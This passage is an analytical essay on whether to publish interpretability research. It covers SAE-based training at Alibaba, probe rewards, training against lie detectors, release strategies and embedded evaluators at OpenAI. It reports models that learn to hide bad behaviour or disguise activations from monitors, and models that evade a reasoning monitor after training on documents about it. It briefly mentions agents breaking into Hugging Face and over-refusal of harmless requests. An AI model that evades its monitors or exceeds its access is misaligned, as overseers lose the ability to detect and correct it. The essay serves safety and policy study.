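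The record looks a little less reassuring now than it did in 2023. Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, later worked with Albert Gu to develop Mamba, a state-space design that builds on H3's layer. Companies such as AI21 Labs and IBM have released language models that combine Mamba with attention. It's hard to say how much Mamba and these models owe to Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads, since research on state-space models was well under way before that work appeared.

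Interpretability might also become more attractive to capabilities researchers as models get more expensive. A commenter on Soares's essay relayed the argument that researchers would look elsewhere for ideas once trial and error became too expensive.

### Alibaba trains with SAE latents

In a more direct example than H3, Alibaba's Qwen Team had by 2026 used SAEs to fix faults in its language models during training and published the method in *Qwen-Scope*.

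One of the faults was answering partly in the wrong language. The team found that a latent for Chinese became steadily more active over the last few tokens before a model slipped into Chinese. It therefore added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

loss = usual loss + λ × sum of ReLU(pre-activation − usual level)

For Chinese, the sum covers the Chinese latents on training text in other languages. A latent's usual level is its average pre-activation on text in the same language as the training text, so the penalty applies only when a Chinese latent is more active than it normally is in, say, English.

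With the larger of two training sets, the penalty cut the share of Qwen3-1.7B's answers that wrongly contained Chinese from 0.81% to 0.22%. For Korean, the share fell from 0.36% to zero. Across two Qwen models, three languages and both training sets, the penalty cut the error rate by more than half in 10 of 12 cases. Both exceptions were for Chinese in the 8-billion-parameter model. With the larger training set, that model's rate fell from 0.96% to 0.66%, compared with 0.70% for two competing methods. General test scores rose or fell by up to about three points.

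Another fault was endless repetition, which is too rare for ordinary reinforcement learning to correct. Training compares a group of answers to each question, and if none of them gets stuck in a loop, the model doesn't learn to avoid loops. The team therefore strengthened the repetition latents while the model wrote one answer in each group, making that answer likely to loop. Repetition soon fell to a very low level in all three models they tried, while ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly.

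The team had first tried, and failed, to produce unusually good answers by steering. Strengthening a latent can't supply the correct steps of a long argument, and it can make the text less fluent. Pushing a model into a mistake is much easier than pushing it into a solution, which limits how much a dictionary can improve capabilities. Even so, the three models trained against repetition scored between 1.4 and 5.9 points higher on a multilingual maths test than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, though two of the three became slightly worse at following instructions.

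The team also used latents to improve safety training. It looked for safety-related latents that the existing examples seldom activated, and had a language model write new examples to activate them. Replacing half of 8,000 real examples with the new ones raised Qwen3-8B's safety accuracy from 71.75% to 77.75%, close to the 78.75% it reached with 120,000 real examples. The whole gain came from the refusal rate for harmless requests, which fell from 34.5% to 20.5%. Customers would certainly notice that improvement, but the success rate of harmful requests rose from 22% to 24%, so it's debatable whether the model became safer.

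Goodfire has gone further in the same direction, using probes instead of an SAE. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims. Normally a strong language model with web search would have to check each claim, which they estimate would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 training steps. Instead, they trained probes to predict that model's verdicts from Gemma's activations and used the probes' scores as the reward, which cost about $3,800. The finished system made 58% fewer false claims, but only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model itself. The rest depended on running the probes alongside it, so that it could correct or withdraw doubtful claims as it wrote.

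Interpretability can therefore improve products now, and any competitor can copy these methods. So far the gains are mostly in reliability. A model that mixes languages in two answers per thousand instead of eight is nicer to use but hardly more powerful. Making a reward about 90 times cheaper could matter more, because the expense of checking answers makes many useful skills hard to train. There is commercial interest in using interpretability this way. Goodfire's February 2026 essay *intentional design* describes a plan to use it to shape what a model learns from each training example.

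### What a dictionary adds to public weights

A tool that can strengthen a model's refusals can in principle weaken them. The question for a group that is about to release a dictionary is how much harm this would add to what people can already do, which is called its marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the dictionary − expected harm without it

When a model's weights are already public, the second term includes everything people can do with the weights alone, such as retraining the model on any examples they like. In AxBench, fine-tuning also changed a model's behaviour more effectively than SAE latents did. A dictionary therefore gives a malicious user one more tool, and usually a weaker one. It might still save them some time, so its marginal risk isn't zero, but most of the risk comes from the weights being public.

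A dictionary for a closed model is of little use to outsiders, so the greater risk comes from publishing details about a deployed product's safeguards. Barez and colleagues warn that people who know how an internal monitor works may be able to avoid it. They want researchers to give the developer time to fix weaknesses in safeguards before publishing them, and they suggest that developers test safeguards against people who know exactly how those safeguards work. They don't think dual use justifies restricting interpretability research in general, because openness also lets outsiders find failures.

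Alibaba relies partly on legal terms to prevent misuse. *Qwen-Scope* acknowledges that interpretability research doesn't yet offer sufficient safeguards against it. The paper forbids using the tools to produce harmful content, or to interfere with a model's capabilities for anything other than scientific research. Read literally, the second ban might cover some of the product work the paper recommends. Such terms can deter a company with lawyers, but they can't stop an anonymous person who has already downloaded the files.

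### Training a model against its own detector

Suppose developers train a model until a lie detector that reads its activations no longer flags any lies. The model may have stopped lying, or it may have learned to represent lies in a way the detector misses, in which case the developers can no longer use the detector to catch them. Many safety researchers therefore want to keep interpretability out of training and use it only to check the finished model.

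The clearest evidence for this concern comes from models' written reasoning. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, OpenAI showed in 2025 that a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning can learn to hide bad behaviour from that monitor. The paper says the same can happen when training feedback is based only on the final answers.

For activations, there is less evidence about what happens during training. In a 2024 paper cited by Prasad and colleagues, Luke Bailey and colleagues found ways to disguise activations from detectors. Prasad's team had more encouraging results. After training, their probes picked out good corrections as well from the new model's activations as from the original's. The model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it hadn't simply become more cautious. A separate model with web search also confirmed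 that fewer of the claims were false, so the training had done more than fool the probes.

But this was a mild test. During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text. The new model couldn't earn a higher reward by rearranging its own activations, so we wouldn't expect it to learn to. Training also lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues say the probes might fail under more pressure.

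Neel Nanda argued in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that a detector may survive having a model trained against it if good behaviour is easier to learn than hiding bad behaviour, because training tends to find the easiest way to lower the loss. He is more worried about developers who refit their detector every hundred steps or so, because the model then has to keep finding new ways to evade it, and simple detectors may eventually stop working at all. If the detector stays fixed, researchers might be able to fit a new one after training, though he says nobody knows this yet.

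He also worries less about training for ordinary product features, such as adapting to the user's language. Alibaba's language penalty falls into this category. It trains directly against the latents, so it could well make them less reliable, but nobody was relying on a latent for Chinese to detect lying.

A commenter on the essay objected that activations are the last place developers can check for problems. If developers train a model on its behaviour, they can still check its written reasoning, and if they train on the reasoning too, they can still check the activations. Once they train on the activations as well, finding no problem there may only mean that it is hidden. The commenter also expected companies to use any profitable method until someone proved that it hides problems, and thought companies should first have to prove that it doesn't.

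Nanda replied that "activations" covers many different tools, and that if simple probes break, more complex ones or models that describe activations in words might still work. He also doubts that there is much to lose so far, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector. But if lie detectors improve, developers will want models on which the detectors still work, which weakens his second point.

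Publishing makes this problem worse only if it leads more developers to train against detectors. *Features as Rewards* could do that by making the method look inexpensive and safe. But publication also lets others test whether the detectors still work after this training. A company that developed the method in private would have less reason to look for evidence that they fail.

### When models read about the methods

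Language models learn from text on the web, including papers about interpretability. Barez and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable model might use published methods to resist analysis, for instance by spreading a computation over many components. They don't report any model that has done this.

The nearest evidence is again about written reasoning. In an artificial test, Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026) found that models trained on documents about a monitor of their reasoning evaded that monitor more often. Anthropic has also studied whether training on documents that merely discuss a behaviour makes a model more likely to show it.

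These experiments are still far from showing that a model can hide from an SAE. Haskins and colleagues wrote their documents specifically for the experiment, while interpretability papers make up a tiny part of ordinary training text. It's also unclear whether a model can control its activations the way it controls what it writes, however much it has read about them.

If this became a problem, developers could leave such papers out of the training data without hiding them from researchers. That would only partly solve it, because a model with web access can look up a paper after training.

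### Weighing a publication

A simple calculation can help a researcher decide whether to publish, even though the inputs are guesses. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that publishing a certain paper has a 30% chance of advancing safety research by one month, and a 5% chance of advancing capabilities by two months. The expected effects are

safety: 0.30 × 1 month = 0.3 months

capabilities: 0.05 × 2 months = 0.1 months

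Publishing does more harm than good only if the harm from a month of capabilities progress is more than three times the benefit from a month of safety progress. Any expected harm from misuse or spoiled detectors would lower this threshold.

People disagree about whether better interpretability is worth faster progress in AI capabilities. A commenter on Soares's essay would accept capabilities being six months further ahead if everyone could then look inside their models with good, widely used tools. The commenter argued that tools, unlike theories, improve mainly because thousands of people use them and complain about them, so secrecy does more harm than it seems to. Soares doubted that sharing findings publicly would in practice both speed up AI and improve humanity's chances.

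The result also depends heavily on unlikely events. If the same paper also had a 1% chance of bringing capabilities forward by two years, the expected capabilities effect would rise from 0.1 to 0.34 months, and the threshold would drop from three to about 0.9. Nobody can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance here. This is why the two researchers who started the 2023 debate thought that a few decisions would account for most of the total effect, and that five harmless minor papers are little evidence about whether a major one is safe. A general theory of how neural networks compute might bring AI forward by two years, but it's hard to see how a new SAE benchmark or a dictionary for an open model could.

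The calculation so far assumes nobody else would make the discovery. Publishing changes less if others would soon make it anyway. The next table continues the example without the 1% chance, and varies how likely each group is to get the result some other way.

| Safety researchers would get it anyway | Capabilities researchers would get it anyway | Safety effect | Capabilities effect | Threshold |
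|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.30 months | 0.10 months | 3 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.06 months | 0.02 months | 3 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.24 months | 0.02 months | 12 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.06 months | 0.08 months | 0.75 |

If capabilities and safety researchers are equally likely to rediscover a result, the threshold stays at three, but only a fifth as much is at stake. The threshold rises to 12 if capabilities researchers would probably find the result themselves and safety researchers wouldn't. Alibaba's training methods may be close to this second case, since a large company with its own SAEs could have discovered the methods and kept them secret from academics.

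The threshold falls below one if safety researchers would get the result without publication, perhaps because the discoverers would send it to them privately, but most capabilities researchers would not. Publishing is then net harmful even if the harm from a month of capabilities progress is slightly smaller than the benefit from a month of safety progress.

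## Sharing with some people and not others

Sharing a finding privately with the right people would keep most of its benefit and avoid most of its risk. But someone has to choose those people, and they have to use the finding only as agreed. AI developers and researchers have tried or proposed several arrangements between full release and secrecy.

### Releasing in stages

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only its smallest version, with 124 million parameters. The company worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam in bulk. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November, after it had found no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI decided each step itself, but the delay could only help until someone else built the same thing. Two researchers from Brown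 University published their own full-size replica in August, three months before OpenAI released the original. (The smallest version, GPT-2 Small, later became a standard model for testing SAEs.)

The Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings together AI companies, academics and other groups, has published guidance on releasing risky research. It distinguishes several options:

- In a staged release, researchers publish weaker versions first and watch what people do with them.
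- In a delayed release, they wait until they are satisfied with the measures against harm.
- In a timed release, they announce the date in advance, so that others can prepare.
- In an evented release, they wait for something to happen elsewhere, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work.

Only a timed release commits the researchers to publishing everything. With the other options they can keep putting it off.

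The Partnership expects these methods to make misuse harder and delay it, but not to prevent it permanently. It also describes ways they can fail. A competitor might use the delay to launch a similar system without safeguards. Researchers might misjudge which parts are safe to publish, and a student might reconstruct the parts they withheld. A company might call its policy responsible when it really wants to protect its intellectual property.

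A group could stage the release of its dictionaries by starting with those for a small model and watching for misuse before releasing more. But watching only helps if the misuse is visible. OpenAI could look for machine-written spam on the web, whereas someone can use a dictionary to weaken a model's refusals unseen on a private computer. Staging is also of little use for ideas, because once a paper explains how to train an SAE, readers can train a larger one.

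### A network of people who make a promise

In his 2023 essay *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares also suggested a network of researchers from different organisations. Members would commit not to use what they learned to advance AI capabilities, and would share their findings freely with each other. One commenter wanted stricter rules, with non-disclosure agreements, central lists of trusted people and organisations, and perhaps a forum off the public internet. The commenter accepted that this would slow research.

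Deciding who can join a sharing network would be hard. The Partnership on AI points out that anyone can claim to be working on a defence against a danger. Checking such claims takes effort, and turning people away invites accusations of gatekeeping. In interpretability, many of the most experienced researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba, which all compete to build better models. Excluding these researchers would deprive the network of much of the field's expertise, but a network that included them would depend on each of them not using at work what they had learned from other members.

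Nobody could easily check that, because applying an idea to a training run leaves no trace, while a leaked document can sometimes be traced. Members would also have to agree on what advances capabilities. Goodfire's method for reducing false claims, for example, could count as safety or capabilities work.

Secrets are also harder to keep in larger groups. By Conjecture's formula, if each of 100 members is 99% reliable, the chance that all of them keep a secret is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Another commenter worried that if only researchers who fear advanced AI hold back, the fastest progress will come from teams that share freely and assume that more capable systems will be aligned anyway.

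Governments face the same problem of choosing whom to include. In August 2026, the US government and leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models, under which certain "trusted partners" get early access. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the administration doesn't plan to publish the framework, and smaller laboratories are unhappy about it. If the criteria are secret, those left out can't tell whether they were excluded for security reasons or because they lacked influence.

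Rivals can cooperate when they don't need to trust each other much. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models and published the results. The models were already public, so neither company had to give its competitor an unreleased one.

### Conditions on a download

Alibaba bans using *Qwen-Scope* for harmful content or for non-scientific interference with a model's capabilities. The download page for one set of dictionaries repeats the ban and gives examples of harmful content, including pornographic, violent and discriminatory material and anything that violates "socialist core values". Anyone who breaks the rules automatically loses permission to use the files and is legally liable. The project's owner has the final say on what the rules mean.

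Losing permission doesn't remove the file from anyone's computer, and Alibaba can't see what people do with it there. The same page includes a short program that loads the language model and a dictionary and lists the active latents. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, people discovered after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 that it could produce images of child sexual abuse. The model was eventually withdrawn, but copies still circulate widely.

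Even a company that wants to follow Alibaba's rules can't be sure in advance which product work counts as forbidden interference, because Alibaba decides how to interpret them.

Safety researchers have a similar problem. Someone who strengthens a latent for toxic text to study its effect will produce toxic text. The exception for scientific research clearly covers interfering with capabilities, but less clearly covers producing harmful content, so terms like these may deter careful researchers more than malicious users.

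A group that wants to enforce its conditions has to keep the file private and let people use it remotely, as Goodfire did with its now-closed Llama 3 website. The group can then refuse requests or block users.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

A developer can also let outsiders examine a closed model without giving them a copy. The outsiders work in the company's offices and on its computers, then publish a report, while the company keeps its weights and trade secrets private. In principle, this could solve the problem, described earlier, that nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can check what these companies report about latents in their own models.

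OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside testers early versions of the company's models, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and letting some of them read the models' reasoning. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI went further and let in one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit safety groups, to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site, and their devices never left the building.

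OpenAI received the external evaluators' full 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026). OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose what it had removed, so readers couldn't know whether something important was missing.

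Anthropic then pledged to give independent evaluators the same level of access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of them gives the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish.

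In October, METR described what it considers adequate access for experiments on unreleased models. Ideally, evaluators could use the same code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee who studies similar questions.

OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026. The table combines the announced terms with what the groups have said.

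| Group | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two public reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | May publish its findings |
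| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, including their unedited reasoning, and selected internal tests | A public report, from which OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information |
| Goodfire | Use interpretability to monitor and debug training runs | The internal activity of OpenAI's models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

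### Who controls the findings

OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence for that finding, but Apollo may then explain how the gap affects its conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls this right to describe the limits on its work "meta-transparency". This clearly improves on the summer's terms, because readers can at least learn that something is missing.

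Another restriction is that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) sets out its terms in the most detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. Transluce controls the text of its report and will list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. But it can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive the complete report, so someone other than the company's managers will see it.

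OpenAI has even more influence over what the evaluators see. Transluce can send only staff OpenAI approves, and OpenAI decides on every request for more access. It can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. Evaluators can report that they were denied access, but not what they would have seen.

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that no assessment is truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what the assessors examine. Mother Jones' publisher discloses that it is suing OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the four projects but noted that none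 of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

The disagreement became public in early December. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial offer and that Apollo could ask for more. Chen added that the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff.

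Neither side has named a request that OpenAI refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), so outsiders can't tell where the limit on access is. Nightingale, another safety non-profit, predicts that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Narrow access would make that likely, because Apollo wants to test whether models have tried to undermine their developers during internal use, and records from one stage of training can't show that.

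Goodfire's project is closest to SAEs, since its researchers will study the internal activity of OpenAI's closed models. But the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026). Mowshowitz compares the project to contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire's findings may still be sound, but it is acting more like a supplier than an auditor. None of the four projects is meant to check OpenAI's published claims about features, such as the role of the "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o.

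Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private, because a developer that sees them can train its model to pass. This may be hard when evaluators work on the company's own computers. The paper *Position* (2025) explores cryptography and special hardware as ways to run a test without either side revealing its material to the other.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and at least two of the dismissals involved contact with outside groups.

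The newsletter Understanding AI collected both sides' accounts. Korbak had coordinated with METR while it investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak reports being told, only verbally, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and says talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni reports being told that OpenAI had lost trust in Balesni for speaking too much to outside safety organisations, but denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

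Wang was told that the reason was opening an executive's email. Wang says OpenAI had granted access to the inbox for recruiting and hadn't acted on a request to remove that access. Wang opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI says its investigation confirmed that all three researchers it dismissed had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. It called this a "significant breach of trust" and said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers had been warning that OpenAI's newer models were becoming harder to monitor through their written reasoning, and Korbak believes they were dismissed for those warnings.

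Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI's public statements don't specify the information or the procedures. But both accounts suggest that the rules were unclear. If Korbak is right, OpenAI dismissed someone over how they did an assigned task and never put the fault in writing. If OpenAI is right, it had procedures, but members of its safety staff either didn't understand them or thought they didn't apply. Conjecture's policy of keeping a written list of who may know each secret would have made such a dispute easier to settle.

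An employee who doesn't know what they're allowed to share will probably say less to outsiders, including evaluators the company has invited. The rules for Apollo's project are clearer. Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with authorised employees, and formal conversations go on record. That protects employees from accidentally saying too much. But anyone who thinks the company is making a mistake has to tell the evaluators on the record, which could discourage the people Apollo most needs to hear from.

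### Announcing a discovery without the details

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They gave the public a warning and a remedy, which is to switch to newer "post-quantum" standards. These are designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics that doesn't have the same weaknesses.

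The warning had begun earlier that week, when US security agencies and eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, called for a faster switch (Mowshowitz, *AI #197*, 2026). *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* (ČT24, 2026) relays Axios's point that officials and companies must warn people without causing panic or helping attackers. Attackers learn from even a vague warning that there is something to find, but people who run vulnerable systems won't replace them without a reason.

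This arrangement protects everyone who still uses the old cryptography, but only until someone else makes the same discovery. That could happen soon, since two companies found weaknesses separately. The companies acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States do such research too, and they plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, outsiders have to take the companies' word for how serious the problem is.

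### Why a patchable flaw is different

The cryptography announcement follows a practice from computer security called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program privately tells whoever maintains it, gives them time to repair it, and only then publishes the details. This works best when one organisation can fix the problem for everyone. In 2025, for instance, a US government institute found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and could report them to the company that ran it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents the case as a model for finding and fixing flaws together.

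The weaknesses in cryptography are a harder case because they lie in the mathematics. No single company can patch them, so many organisations have to replace their systems. But a replacement already exists, and the need for secrecy will shrink as more organisations switch to it.

A general scientific insight has no such fix. The Partnership on AI gives the example of a method for making realistic fake videos. It exploits a weakness in human eyesight, so there is nobody to notify who could repair it. Researchers could tell people who work on detecting fakes, but it is difficult to find the right ones without revealing that the method exists.

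If interpretability researchers discover how to get past a company's internal monitor, they can tell the company privately so it can fix the monitor before they publish. If they find a direction that switches off refusals in an open model, the developer can improve the next version but can't repair the copies people have already downloaded. When Olsson and colleagues described induction heads in 2022, they had no flaw to report. If they had kept the idea private to slow capabilities research, there would have been no obvious date to release it, and safety researchers would have had to do without it too.
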